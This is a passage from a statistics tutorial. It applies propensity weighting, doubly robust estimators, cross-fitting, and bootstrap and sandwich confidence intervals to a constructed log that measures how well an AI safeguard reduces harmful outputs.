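Capping makes more sense when an enormous weight probably comes from a bad propensity model, although fixing the model is better. Kang and Schafer advise against deleting the units with huge weights instead, because those units provide the best information about the cases that are hardest to observe. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, keeps propensities between 0.025 and 0.975, which caps weights at 40, and recommends reporting the rule along with the share of observations outside the limits. That rule would change nothing in the constructed log. A developer who caps any weights should also publish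 the uncapped estimate.

Stabilising is a milder way to shrink the weights. It multiplies each weight by the overall share of conversations with that exposure, 0.17 for exposed and 0.83 for unexposed. The exposed weights become 0.21 and 1.7, and the unexposed weights become 4.15 and 0.92. Stabilised weights should average 1 in each group, and an average far from 1 is a sign of a problem with the propensity model. For a single on-or-off exposure, stabilising doesn't change the normalised estimate because the multiplier cancels, but it matters when exposure changes over time. Some authors, including Karim, confusingly call the normalised estimator "stabilized".

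### Checking balance

Weighting should give both groups the same mix of features. Analysts usually check this with the standardised difference, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by a typical standard deviation. They commonly treat anything above 0.1 as a concern. For the share of high-risk conversations, the standardised difference is 1.2 before weighting (47% against 2.4%) and zero afterwards. Capping the exposed group's weights at 5 would leave it at about 0.22, so this check would detect the imbalance caused by the cap.

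The balance check should include combinations of features, such as high-risk requests from new accounts, and the extremes of a continuous risk score. These are more revealing than the average of each feature in the propensity model, because a logistic regression tends to balance those averages even when it is wrong in other ways.

None of this uses the outcomes. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, another reply to Kang and Schafer, count this as an advantage of propensity scores over outcome models, because the analyst can settle on a model before seeing the estimated effect and so cannot choose the one that gives a welcome answer. A developer evaluating its own safeguard has an obvious reason to settle on the model first. But as the spironolactone study showed, good balance on recorded features does not show whether unrecorded ones are balanced.

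### When the system records its own probabilities

Horvitz and Thompson did not have to estimate propensities, because a survey's designer decides how likely each person is to be included. Likewise, if a system applies the safeguard by a random draw and stores the probability it used, the developer knows the weights exactly and does not need to estimate them with a propensity model, which could be wrong. Unrecorded confounders are also not a concern, because exposure depends only on the stored probability and the draw.

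The number stored for weighting has to be the probability of exposure to the safeguard at the moment of the decision, not a classifier's risk score. The log also needs to record every later override, such as a customer's setting that turns the safeguard off after the random assignment.

A developer with a fixed threshold could create such probabilities by switching the safeguard on for a random 2% of requests below the threshold. Each of those requests would have a weight of 50, so the estimate would be noisy, but it would be directly relevant to deciding whether to extend the safeguard. Switching the safeguard off at random for requests above the threshold is much harder to justify.

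Even when the probabilities are known, weights based on the observed shares can give a more precise estimate. Suppose the draw exposed 9,180 low-risk conversations in the constructed log instead of the expected 9,000. With the recorded weight of 10, they would count as 91,800 conversations, when there are only 90,000. A weight based on the observed share would make them count as 90,000.

### Augmented IPW

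An analyst who has both an outcome model and a propensity model can combine them. Write Q₁(L) and Q₀(L) for the outcome model's predicted rates of harm with the safeguard on and off. The augmented IPW estimate is the average, over all conversations, of

Q₁(L) − Q₀(L) + A × (Y − Q₁(L)) / e(L) − (1 − A) × (Y − Q₀(L)) / (1 − e(L))

The part Q₁(L) − Q₀(L) is ordinary g-computation, and the remaining terms correct it. In an exposed conversation, Y − Q₁(L) is the outcome model's error, and dividing by e(L) scales these errors up to represent the whole log. The last term does the same for unexposed conversations.

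Suppose the outcome model ignores risk and predicts 2.41% for every conversation with the safeguard on. Among the 8,000 exposed high-risk conversations it expects 192.5 harmful outputs and misses 207.5 of the 400. Among the 9,000 low-risk ones it expects 216.5 when there were nine, so it overshoots by 207.5. The correct weights turn these misses into

207.5 × 1.25 − 207.5 × 10 ≈ −1,816 harmful outputs per 100,000

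or −1.82 points. Adding that to 2.41% gives the true 0.59%. The same calculation moves the prediction without the safeguard from 0.44% to 1.18%. A correct propensity model has thus repaired a useless outcome model.

Suppose instead that the outcome model is right and the propensity model ignores risk. The outcome model's errors average zero within each kind of conversation, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the g-computation estimate is unchanged. If both models ignore risk, the errors average zero within each exposure group, so the correction is again zero and the estimate stays biased.

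| Outcome model | Propensity model | G-computation | IPW | Augmented IPW |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses risk | Uses risk | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Ignores risk | Uses risk | +1.97 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Uses risk | Ignores risk | −0.59 | +1.97 | −0.59 |
| Ignores risk | Ignores risk | +1.97 | +1.97 | +1.97 |

Statisticians call an estimator with this property doubly robust. Karim gives the large-sample bias as a formula. For the rate with the safeguard on, where starred quantities are the models' values and unstarred ones are the truth, it is the average of

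[(e* − e) / e*] × (Q₁* − Q₁)

The bias of augmented IPW is a product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either error is zero and usually small if both are small. Suppose the propensity model estimates the probability of exposure in low-risk conversations as 8% when it is 10%, and the outcome model estimates their rate of harm as 0.15% when it is 0.1%. G-computation is then off by 0.045 percentage points, plain IPW by 0.023, and augmented IPW by 0.011.

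Dividing by e* can greatly magnify errors in the outcome model when e* is very small. If the propensity model estimated exposure in low-risk conversations at 0.1% instead of 10%, the same modest error in the outcome model would produce a bias of −4.5 points, and the estimated rate of harm would be about −3.9%.

### Targeted maximum likelihood

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation uses the same two models but adjusts the outcome model's predictions instead of adding a correction at the end. The analyst fits a small logistic regression that shifts the predictions in proportion to the inverse probability weights, with the size of the shift chosen so that the weighted prediction errors sum to zero. The estimated effect is the average shifted prediction with the safeguard on minus the average with it off. Each shifted prediction is still a probability, so the estimated rate of harm cannot be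 negative.

Targeted maximum likelihood is equivalent to augmented IPW in large samples, and on good data the two give nearly the same estimate. Karim applied both to a survey of 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom had quit, to estimate how much weight quitting adds. Augmented IPW gave 3.32 kg, targeted maximum likelihood 3.33 kg, g-computation 3.27 kg and IPW 3.19 kg. Changing how the analysis split the data moved the doubly robust estimates by up to 0.07 kg, and changing the software moved them by up to 0.18 kg. These differences are all small compared with the margin of error, about ±0.9 kg. But the two methods can disagree when overlap is poor, or when flexible models make predictions for the same data they were fitted to.

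### When both models are slightly wrong

An analyst seldom has a model that is exactly right, so the bottom row of the table above, where both models are wrong, matters more than the promise of double robustness suggests. Kang and Schafer studied this case in a simulation where the task was to estimate an average with about half of the values missing. Estimating the rate of harm with the safeguard on everywhere is the same task, because only exposed conversations show what happens with the safeguard on.

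The true average outcome was 210. Four hidden variables determined both the outcome and the chance of observing it, and the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. Models built on these distorted versions looked trustworthy. In a sample of 200, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation, and each wrong model's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of its correct counterpart. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 units each, with both models wrong.

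| Method | Bias | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outcome regression (g-computation) | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Normalised IPW | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Augmented IPW | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

When both models were wrong, the doubly robust method did worst by every measure. Its root mean squared error was 12.96 in samples of 200 and higher in samples of 1,000. When at least one model was right, its error in samples of 1,000 was never above 1.75. Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

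Robins and colleagues reran the simulation and traced the extreme errors to a few very large weights. In one sample, the wrong propensity model gave a unit a weight of 17,068 instead of the correct 38.7, and the augmented IPW estimate of the average was −2,213. Removing two such samples out of 1,000 cut the variance of the estimates from about 6,850 to 890.

They also argued that the example happened to suit regression, because a straight line fitted to the observed half extrapolated unusually well to the missing half. To show this, they swapped which half was observed and kept everything else the same. Regression then had a mean squared error of 26.6, higher than any of the doubly robust methods. Augmented IPW had 11.5, and plain IPW, which had performed very badly in the original version, had the lowest error at 6.4. An analyst with real data would not know which situation applied.

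Ridgeway and McCaffrey blamed the logistic regression used to estimate the propensities. They replaced it with a boosted model, which adds up many small step-shaped adjustments and so rarely predicts probabilities very close to 0 or 1. They chose the number of adjustments that gave the best covariate balance. With both the propensity and outcome models still using the distorted variables, the error of augmented IPW fell from 51.3 times that of outcome regression to 0.9 times. When they added an interaction that the outcome model missed, the ratio fell from 139 to 0.6.

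These replies make a good case that the failure came from the weights and not from combining two models. The regression results shouldn't reassure anyone studying safeguards, because the true variables in Kang and Schafer's simulation explained more than 99% of the outcome's variance. No recorded feature predicts harmful outputs anywhere near that well. Tiny propensities are a danger in safeguard studies too, because many safeguards almost never run on ordinary requests.

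Tan (2007), in *Comment*, explains that the weights can still be useful because large weights show explicitly that the estimate is uncertain, whereas outcome regression extrapolates without any visible sign. An analyst can check the largest weights even if the final estimate comes from g-computation.

Robins and colleagues also suggest a check that suits deployment logs well. The analyst fits several propensity models and several outcome models, then computes the doubly robust estimate for every pair. If one of the propensity models is right, all the estimates that use it should agree apart from chance, whichever outcome model they use. The same holds for a correct outcome model. If no model gives consistent estimates across its pairings, that is evidence that none of the models is right.

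### Machine-learned models and cross-fitting

Machine learning makes it less likely that a model has the wrong form, but the error of a flexible model shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The error of a correctly specified logistic regression shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as much data makes it ten times smaller. The same increase might make a flexible model's error only about three times smaller. If an analyst uses such a model in g-computation or IPW, its error can remain large compared with the width of the confidence interval. In a doubly robust estimator, the bias depends on the product of the errors in the outcome and propensity models. If each error becomes about three times smaller, their product becomes roughly ten times smaller, and so does the width of the confidence interval.

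Flexible models can also memorise their training data. A model fitted to a conversation with a harmful output may predict harm for exactly that conversation, so its error there is close to zero and the correction term makes almost no correction. Cross-fitting prevents this by using each model to predict only for data it was not fitted to. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, fits both models on four, and predicts for the fifth. After repeating this for each part, the analyst puts all the predictions into the augmented IPW formula. Each user's conversations should all go in the same part, because a model could otherwise memorise some of a user's requests and then predict for repeats of them.

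In *Machine learning for causal inference*, Zivich and Breskin (2020) tested how much cross-fitting helps. They simulated 2,000 datasets of 3,000 people each, based on the use of statins to prevent heart disease. Treatment and outcome both depended on the covariates through curves and sudden thresholds. The study compared simple logistic models, which missed these features, with an ensemble that included random forests and a neural network. Its version of cross-fitting splits the data into three parts, so that the propensity and outcome models are also trained on different people, and repeats the random split 100 times.

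| Estimator | Bias, simple models (points) | Coverage | Bias, machine learning (points) | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| G-computation | −2.3 | 72.3% | 2.6 | 56.5% |
| IPW | −2.2 | 86.6% | 1.0 | 94.8% |
| Augmented IPW | −1.6 | 84.4% | 0.4 | 91.3% |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | −1.7 | 84.9% | −0.2 | 89.5% |
| Augmented IPW, cross-fitted | −1.5 | 92.4% | −0.1 | 95.6% |
| Targeted maximum likelihood, cross-fitted | −1.8 | 91.4% | 0.0 | 95.2% |

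G-computation performed worse with machine learning, and its 95% intervals then contained the true value only slightly more than half the time. The doubly robust estimators removed most of the bias, but their intervals were too narrow until cross-fitting widened them, from 6.6 to 8.2 points for augmented IPW. IPW also reached 95% coverage, but its bias was one point and its intervals were 9 points wide. Cross-fitting did not reduce the bias of the simple models, and it raised their coverage only by widening their intervals.

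*Nonparametric Double Robustness* (Naimi and Kennedy, 2017) reports similar results from an earlier simulation, which used 10,000 datasets at each of five sample sizes from 50 to 1,200. With machine learning, g-computation and IPW were considerably biased even with the right confounders, while the doubly robust methods were much less biased. G-computation did best when its model was correct and simple.

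Both studies used a few hand-made scenarios. Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *All models are wrong, but which are useful?*, instead drew thousands of scenarios at random, all with yes-or-no treatments and outcomes. Targeted maximum likelihood and a method based on decision trees had substantially less bias than the simple models in large samples with interactions and curved relationships, and did only slightly worse in small, simple ones. But the researchers deliberately excluded scenarios where overlap nearly failed.

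Aurensanz-Crespo, Rodríguez-Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods*, varied the overlap, which they measured as the area shared by the two groups' propensity distributions. This would be 55% in the constructed log. At 80% every method estimated the average effect well, and at 50% or below every method did poorly. Between those levels, IPW and targeted maximum likelihood were the most reliable for the average effect, while g-computation performed best for the effect on the exposed.

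The result for g-computation and the average effect needs some caution because the simulations favoured weighting. The treatment worked only for people whose propensity was at least one half. The outcome regression could not represent this jump in the effect, whereas the propensity model had exactly the right form.

### Text features and rare harm

Flexible models are most tempting for text, because the opening request contains a log's richest information about risk. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, show the basic procedure for an outcome model. They fine-tuned a language model on four-fifths of their texts to predict the outcomes of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been held out once. Their treatment was a change to the text, such as making a post angrier, so the rest of their method doesn't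 carry over to a safeguard that is separate from the request.

Tuning a propensity model for text to balance the exposed and unexposed groups, as Ridgeway and McCaffrey did, is safer than tuning it to predict exposure as accurately as possible. Kang and Schafer point out that IPW breaks down as the model's predictions improve, because the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 and some weights become extremely large. Zivich and Breskin add that splitting the data can create gaps in overlap by chance, which are hard to spot across hundreds of fitted models.

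Cross-fitting also needs enough harmful outputs in every part. In Zivich and Breskin's simulation, about 30% of people had the outcome, so each third of the data contained about 300 cases. Splitting the constructed log into three would leave about three harmful outputs per part among the exposed low-risk conversations, too few for any algorithm to learn much from. An analyst could instead keep the outcome model very simple and use machine learning only for the propensity model, since each part has thousands of exposed conversations. If the propensity model is good, the correction term will correct for what the outcome model misses.

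## Confidence intervals from the bootstrap and the sandwich formula

G-computation and weighting both estimate an average effect of −0.59 percentage points in the constructed log. Another 100,000 conversations from the same source would give a slightly different estimate, because the number of harmful outputs in each group varies by chance. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, and a 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

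Regression software prints standard errors for the model's coefficients, but analysts estimate a safeguard's effect in several steps, and chance errors in the early steps carry over into the later ones. Analysts mainly account for this with the bootstrap, which repeats all the steps on resampled data, or the sandwich formula, which calculates standard errors from the equations that the steps solve.

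### The standard error by hand

With only two risk levels, we can calculate by hand the variance that both methods should reproduce. The estimate is a weighted sum of four rates of harm, with weights of 0.1 for the high-risk rates and 0.9 for the low-risk ones. A rate p from n independent conversations has variance p(1 − p)/n, and multiplying the rate by a weight w multiplies its variance by w².

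| Risk level | Safeguard | Conversations | Harmful outputs | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | On | 8,000 | 400 | 10% |
| High | Off | 2,000 | 200 | 72% |
| Low | On | 9,000 | 9 | 14% |
| Low | Off | 81,000 | 162 | 3% |

Chance variation in the share of high-risk conversations adds less than half a percent to the variance. If the conversations are independent, the standard error is 0.079 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.74 to −0.44. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 2,000 high-risk conversations without the safeguard, so recording more ordinary traffic would barely narrow the interval.

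The ratio of the two rates is 0.5, with a confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.59. The nine harmful outputs in exposed low-risk conversations account for about a third of the variance of the log ratio, compared with 14% of the variance of the difference between the rates.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the log as a stand-in for the source it came from:

1. Draw 100,000 conversations from the log at random with replacement. Some will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
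2. Run the whole analysis on this copy. Refit the propensity model, recompute the weights, refit any outcome model, redo any correction for the judge's errors, and estimate the effect.
3. Repeat the first two steps hundreds or thousands of times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the estimates as the standard error. Alternatively, sort the estimates and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

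Analysts are most tempted to shorten the second step, which includes re-estimating the weights in every copy. If they reuse the original weights, the spread of the estimates leaves out the variation that comes from estimating the weights. The same applies to choices made after looking at the data, so an analyst who used an algorithm to pick the features should rerun it in every copy.

A standard error needs fewer bootstrap copies than a percentile interval. With 200 copies, the standard error is uncertain by about 5%, which is usually tolerable, but a 95% percentile interval has only five estimates beyond each end. With 2,000 copies, it would have 50.

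### The sandwich formula

The sandwich formula needs only one pass through the data. It starts by writing every step of the analysis as an equation that sums to zero over the log. An average is a simple example, because the average μ is the number that makes the sum of Y − μ equal zero. Zivich and Lu write g-computation as a stack of such equations. Leaving out their term for missing outcomes, each conversation contributes four layers:

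1. (Y − m(A, L; β)) × X
2. m(1, L; β) − μ₁
3. m(0, L; β) − μ₀
4. (μ₁ − μ₀) − δ

The first layer fits the outcome model m, where X contains the model's inputs and β its coefficients. For a logistic regression, the software already solves this equation. The second layer averages the model's predictions with the safeguard on, the third averages them with it off, and the fourth takes the difference, δ.

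For inverse probability weighting, the first layer fits the propensity model, and the next two compute the weighted rates:

1. (A − e(L; α)) × X
2. A × (Y − μ₁) / e(L; α)
3. (1 − A) × (Y − μ₀) / (1 − e(L; α))
4. (μ₁ − μ₀) − δ

Now write θ for the true values of all the unknowns in a stack, θ̂ for their estimates and ψ for one conversation's contributions. The estimates make the average of ψ zero. If they are close to the truth, a straight-line approximation gives

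0 = average of ψ(θ̂) ≈ average of ψ(θ) − B × (θ̂ − θ)

where B is the average of −dψ/dθ, a matrix that describes how fast each equation changes as each unknown changes. Solving for the error gives

θ̂ − θ ≈ B⁻¹ × average of ψ(θ)

The average of n independent contributions has variance M/n, where M is the average of ψψᵀ. The variance of the estimates is therefore

B⁻¹ M (B⁻¹)ᵀ / n

The formula is called a sandwich because M is the "meat" between two "bread" matrices. The entries of B that link layers account for how uncertainty in one layer affects another. In g-computation, for example, the second layer depends on β, so error in the outcome model's coefficients affects the estimate of μ₁.

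Leaving out the first layer can greatly understate the uncertainty. If an analyst averages the 100,000 predicted differences from the constructed log and computes the standard error of that average in the usual way, the result is 0.005 points. This is about 17 times too small because the calculation treats the model's predicted rates as exact.

The full stack gives 0.079 points, the same as the hand calculation, and the bootstrap would give nearly the same result. The formula also shows how much each conversation affects the estimate. Each harmful output in an unexposed high-risk conversation moves the estimate by about −0.0045 points, and the 200 such outputs together account for two-thirds of the variance.

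The main advantage of the sandwich formula is speed. In *Empirical sandwich variance estimator for iterated conditional expectation g-computation*, Zivich, Ross and colleagues (2023) estimated how common high blood pressure would be among 5,657 people if none had smoked. The sandwich interval took 5.7 seconds, or 0.8 seconds when they fitted the models first, while 500 bootstrap copies took 40 seconds. The intervals were almost identical, at 15.7% to 19.3% for the sandwich and 15.6% to 19.4% for the bootstrap.

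The sandwich formula is less flexible than the bootstrap. An analyst needs a new stack of equations for each combination of models, although software can now do the calculus. Zivich and Lu also warn that if the data guided the choice of variables, the stack must include that choice too. Repeating the choice inside a bootstrap is often easier than writing it as an equation.

### When software treats the weights as known

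A common shortcut for weighting is to run a weighted regression of harm on exposure with "robust" standard errors. These also come from a sandwich formula, but one that leaves out the estimation of the propensity model and so treats the estimated weights as known.

For the average effect (ATE), the shortcut is conservative, so the interval is too wide if anything. Estimated weights correct for accidental imbalances in the log, such as the earlier draw that exposed 9,180 low-risk conversations instead of 9,000, but the shortcut's standard error does not account for this correction. In the constructed log, the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.081 points instead of 0.079.

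The effect on the exposed (ATT) has no such guarantee. Reifeis and Hudgens (2020) proved in *On variance of the treatment effect in the treated* that the shortcut can err in either direction. They then simulated four scenarios, each with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people.

| Share exposed | Correct standard error ÷ shortcut | Coverage, shortcut | Coverage, full stack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16% | 1.31 | 87% | 95% |
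| 74% | 0.56 | 100% | 95% |
| 73% | 1.10 | 93% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 100% | 94% |

In the first scenario, few people were exposed, and the confounder affected the outcome only in the unexposed. A plausible safeguard would fit this description if it ran on a small part of the traffic and reduced the rate of harm in risky conversations to that in ordinary ones. Its effect on the exposed depends heavily on how many risky conversations the exposed group contains. The weights change with that mix, but the shortcut treats them as fixed and so leaves out this variation.

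In the constructed log, the shortcut's error is negligible. The ATT is −2.41 points, with an interval from −3.07 to −1.75. Its standard error is 0.337 with the full stack and 0.341 with the shortcut. These are close because chance variation in the harmful outputs matters much more than chance variation in the mix. Still, an analyst can't know in advance which way the shortcut errs, so it is safer to use the full stack or a bootstrap that refits the propensity model.

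### How large a sample the methods need

The sandwich formula and the bootstrap both rely on large-sample approximations, though this is less obvious for the bootstrap. Austin (2022), in *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting*, tested how large the sample has to be. The simulations covered 45 scenarios, combining samples of 250, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 people with treated shares from 10% to 90% in ten-point steps. Ten covariates affected both treatment and outcome. The yes-or-no outcome would have occurred in 20% of people if no one had been treated, and treatment lowered this by two percentage points.

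Austin repeated each scenario 1,000 times and computed two standard errors each time. The sandwich standard error accounted for the estimation of the propensity model, and the bootstrap standard error came from 200 resamples, with the propensity model refitted in each. Both confidence intervals extended 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Weights | More accurate standard error | Where both methods undercovered |
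|---|---|---|
| ATE | Bootstrap up to 1,000 people; no difference from 5,000 | Up to 1,000 people, with very low or very high exposure |
| ATT | Bootstrap up to 1,000 people, if exposure was moderate or high | Up to 1,000 people, with very high exposure |
| Overlap weights and the similar matching weights | Both accurate | Coverage was generally close to 95% |

The bootstrap improved coverage in the difficult cases but did not bring it up to 95%. Austin suspects that residual imbalance kept coverage low. The weighted groups still differed in their recorded covariates in the scenarios with poor coverage, and such imbalance can bias the estimate. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the standard errors in those scenarios also tended to be too small. A small effective sample size does not explain the poor coverage, since Austin found that the effective sample size for ATE weights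 was highest at the extremes of exposure, where coverage was worst.

Poor overlap had a similar effect. With 1,000 people, half of them exposed, Austin varied how well the covariates predicted treatment, as measured by the c-statistic, which is the chance that the propensity model scores a random exposed person above a random unexposed one. When the c-statistic was 0.85 or more, both methods underestimated the standard error of the ATE. Dropping people with propensities below 0.02 or above 0.98 mostly fixed this, though it also changed the population under study. The c-statistic in the constructed log is 0.72.

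The number of harmful outputs limits precision more than the number of conversations does, so these problems can affect a log of 100,000 conversations as well as small medical studies. Austin's samples of 1,000 had about 200 people with the outcome, and the samples of 5,000 had about 1,000. The constructed log has 771 harmful outputs, which puts it between those two sizes. A log a tenth as large would fall well below both.

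### Evidence from survival studies

In *Simulating Data From Marginal Structural Models for a Survival Time Outcome*, Seaman and Keogh (2024) compared the methods in a harder setting, where treatment could change at each of ten visits and the outcome was the time until an event. They simulated 1,000 datasets per scenario and computed confidence intervals with the sandwich shortcut and with a percentile bootstrap that used 1,000 copies. The table shows the range of coverage across the five coefficients in their model and two strengths of association between risk and survival.

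| How strongly patients' features drove treatment | People | Sandwich coverage | Bootstrap coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakly | 1,000 | 94–96% | 94–95% |
| Weakly | 250 | 92–95% | 93–95% |
| Strongly | 1,000 | 91–93% | 92–94% |
| Strongly | 250 | 89–93% | 93–95% |

The bootstrap did better than the sandwich formula when treatment depended strongly on patients' features, as the use of a safeguard often depends on risk, but the choice of method hardly mattered when that dependence was weak. Seaman and Keogh say that adding the propensity layer to the sandwich formula would not have made it perform as well as the bootstrap, because this addition is known to lower the estimated variance and so would have narrowed the intervals.

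Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues seem to contradict this when they state that sandwich intervals are generally wider and more conservative than bootstrap intervals. They used the sandwich in their own simulations and did not compare it with the bootstrap. Their description fits the shortcut in large samples, where the shortcut overstates the variance of the ATE. In small samples, the evidence suggests that bootstrap intervals are wider. Austin also analysed subsets drawn from 9,107 heart attack patients, and the bootstrap standard error for the ATE was larger than the sandwich standard error until the subset reached about 2,000 people.

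The ordinary bootstrap is not always the best choice for sparse data either. Limozin, Seaman and Su (2025), in *Inference procedures in sequential trial emulation with survival outcomes*, compared several methods in simulations that included low event rates and few treated patients. In small and moderate samples of this kind, a bootstrap variant that approximates each refit from the original fit, without rerunning the model, had the best coverage and was faster than the ordinary bootstrap. With large samples and more frequent events, the sandwich formula had the best coverage.

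For a safeguard log, it is reasonable to compute both intervals and investigate if they differ noticeably. Agreement is weaker evidence that the intervals are accurate, since both were too narrow in Austin's hardest scenarios.

### Conversations from the same user

So far we have assumed that conversations are independent. In practice, one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, because someone who seeks harmful help once is more likely to seek it again. Another conversation from the same user therefore adds less information than a conversation from a new user.

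If every user has m conversations, and the contributions of any two of them to the estimate have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the constructed log came from 5,000 users with 20 conversations each, and the correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the standard error rises from 0.079 to 0.110 points, and the correct interval runs from −0.81 to −0.37. An analyst who ignored the clustering would report intervals that contain the true effect only about 84% of the time.

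A few heavy users make this much worse. If 50 of the 5,000 users produced half of the conversations, the design effect with the same correlation would be about 26, and coverage would fall to roughly 30%. Clustering lowers coverage less when each user has conversations both with and without the safeguard, because the user's general tendency towards harm partly cancels out of the comparison.

Both methods are easy to correct by treating users as the independent units. In the bootstrap, the analyst draws 5,000 users with replacement instead of 100,000 conversations, and takes all the conversations of each user drawn. In the sandwich formula, the analyst adds up each user's contributions before computing the meat, which gives the cluster-robust variance. Contributions from the same user, which tend to share a sign, are then no longer treated as independent. Limozin and colleagues face the same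 problem with a cohort of women with HIV, in which one woman can enter up to five emulated trials. The trials have 1,641 entries, but only 584 women attended the first visit, so the methods have to allow for correlation between entries from the same woman.

The right level for clustering is the one at which conversations share causes of harm or at which the safeguard is assigned. If each business customer decides whether to use the safeguard, the clusters should be customers, even if each has thousands of users.

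The bootstrap and the sandwich formula both need many clusters. Suppose a developer has five customers and averages the safeguard's effect over them. Resampling five customers can produce only 126 different combinations, and the resulting standard error is too small on average. If the customers' effects are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval from the bootstrap standard error covers the true average about 85% of the time. Computing the standard error from the ordinary standard deviation of the five effects, and using a multiplier of 2.78 from the t distribution instead of 1.96, restores 95% coverage but makes the interval much wider.

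If only two of the five customers use the safeguard, about 9% of the bootstrap copies will contain only exposed or only unexposed customers and allow no comparison. In the extreme case, the safeguard arrives with a new model version, which leaves one version with it and one without. No formula can then estimate how much harm varies between versions for other reasons, however many conversations each version has had.

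Confidence intervals can also have incorrect coverage in evaluations of language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested intervals based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96 multiplier. In small datasets, neither the simple nor the clustered intervals had correct coverage.

### Groups without any harmful outputs

Both methods can fail when harm is rare, even if the conversations are independent. In a log a tenth the size of the constructed one, the exposed low-risk group would have 900 conversations and an expected 0.9 harmful outputs. The chance of no harmful outputs in that group is 0.999^900, or 41%.

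When the log contains no harmful outputs, every bootstrap copy also contains none, because resampling draws only from outcomes in the log. The estimated rate p is therefore zero in every copy and appears to have no uncertainty. The sandwich formula has the same defect, since its variance estimate, p(1 − p)/n, is zero when p is zero.

Suppose the unexposed low-risk group has 16 harmful outputs in 8,100 conversations, close to the expected number. Both methods then estimate that the safeguard cuts low-risk harm by 0.20 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.29 to −0.10. The true effect of −0.10 is at the edge of this interval. The interval for the percentage reduction misses the true value of 50%, because the reduction is 100% in every bootstrap copy.

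Exact and score intervals avoid this. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. For zero harmful outputs in 900 conversations, it runs from 0 to 0.41%, and this upper limit is twice the rate without the safeguard. The Wilson score interval computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, and gives an upper limit of 0.43%. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals for two rates into an interval for their difference, which here runs from −0.32 to +0.23 points. Because this interval includes zero, the log is too small to show whether the safeguard helps in low-risk conversations.

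*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that bootstrap intervals also undercovered in small samples, and it recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The Bayesian approach extends easily to the average effect. The analyst describes the plausible values of each of the four rates with a probability distribution, then draws a value from each distribution and computes the effect, repeating these two steps thousands of times. The starting assumption about each rate strongly affects the result when a group has no harmful outputs, so the analyst should report that assumption and try alternatives.

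A penalised model, such as the Firth regression described earlier, keeps the estimated rate above zero. With a separate rate for this group, it would treat 0 in 900 as 0.5 in 901, or 0.055%. But bootstrapping the model would still give too narrow an interval, because the estimate would be almost the same 0.055% in every bootstrap copy. The analyst needs an interval from the penalised likelihood, which measures how much worse the model fits as the coefficient moves away from its best value.

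Published simulations can hide this difficulty. In samples of 100 people with a rare outcome, Aurensanz-Crespo and colleagues found that one of the two groups had no events in 8.5% to 15.7% of samples. None of the methods they tested gave valid results for these samples, so they excluded these samples when measuring performance. Zivich and colleagues had a related problem when they fitted models only to the people who had followed a given treatment plan. With 250 people, the fit failed in up to 6% of simulations, and coverage in the rest fell as low as 91%.

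### Extreme weights and flexible models

The bootstrap can also create gaps in overlap that the log does not have. If a topic has only three exposed conversations, about 5% of the copies will contain none of them. In other copies, one of the three will appear several times, and its weight will change when the propensity model is refit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Estimation for Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, warn that such copies can make the standard error unstable.

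They propose estimating the propensity scores once, on the original log, and then resampling the conversations with their scores attached. This breaks the rule about refitting everything, but theory justifies it for augmented IPW and the average effect, because estimating the propensity does not change that estimator's variance in large samples. With plain weighting, it would make the intervals too wide, as the shortcut does. The justification does not carry over directly to overlap weights, where the propensity score helps define the population as well as the weights.

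Li and colleagues also study the wild bootstrap, which requires no refitting. It multiplies each conversation's estimated contribution to the error by a random number and measures how much the total varies across draws.

Extreme weights also make the sandwich formula less reliable. *Variance estimation for the average treatment effects on the treated* (2022) found that the calculation sometimes produced no result in small samples, and did so more often as the sample shrank. With 50 people, the formula worked fairly well for the effect on the treated but not for the effect on the untreated. Since the sample was the same size for both, the study attributes the failures to extreme weights.

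Every method that relies only on the log can understate uncertainty when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose exposed conversations of a certain kind should each have a weight of 1,000, and the log contains five of them. If 2% of such conversations are harmful, there is about a 90% chance that none of the five is. The estimate will then be too low and the interval too narrow, because the log lacks the harmful output that would have widened the interval. Drawing more bootstrap copies cannot fix this, because they are all resampled from the same log.

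The standard bootstrap may also not be valid when the propensity and outcome models use flexible machine learning. It is valid if small changes in the data cause small, regular changes in the estimate. Li and colleagues note that the usual proof requires both models to come from a limited class of functions, a requirement many machine-learning methods do not meet. Resampling also undermines cross-fitting, because copies of the same conversation can end up in both the training and the held-out parts.

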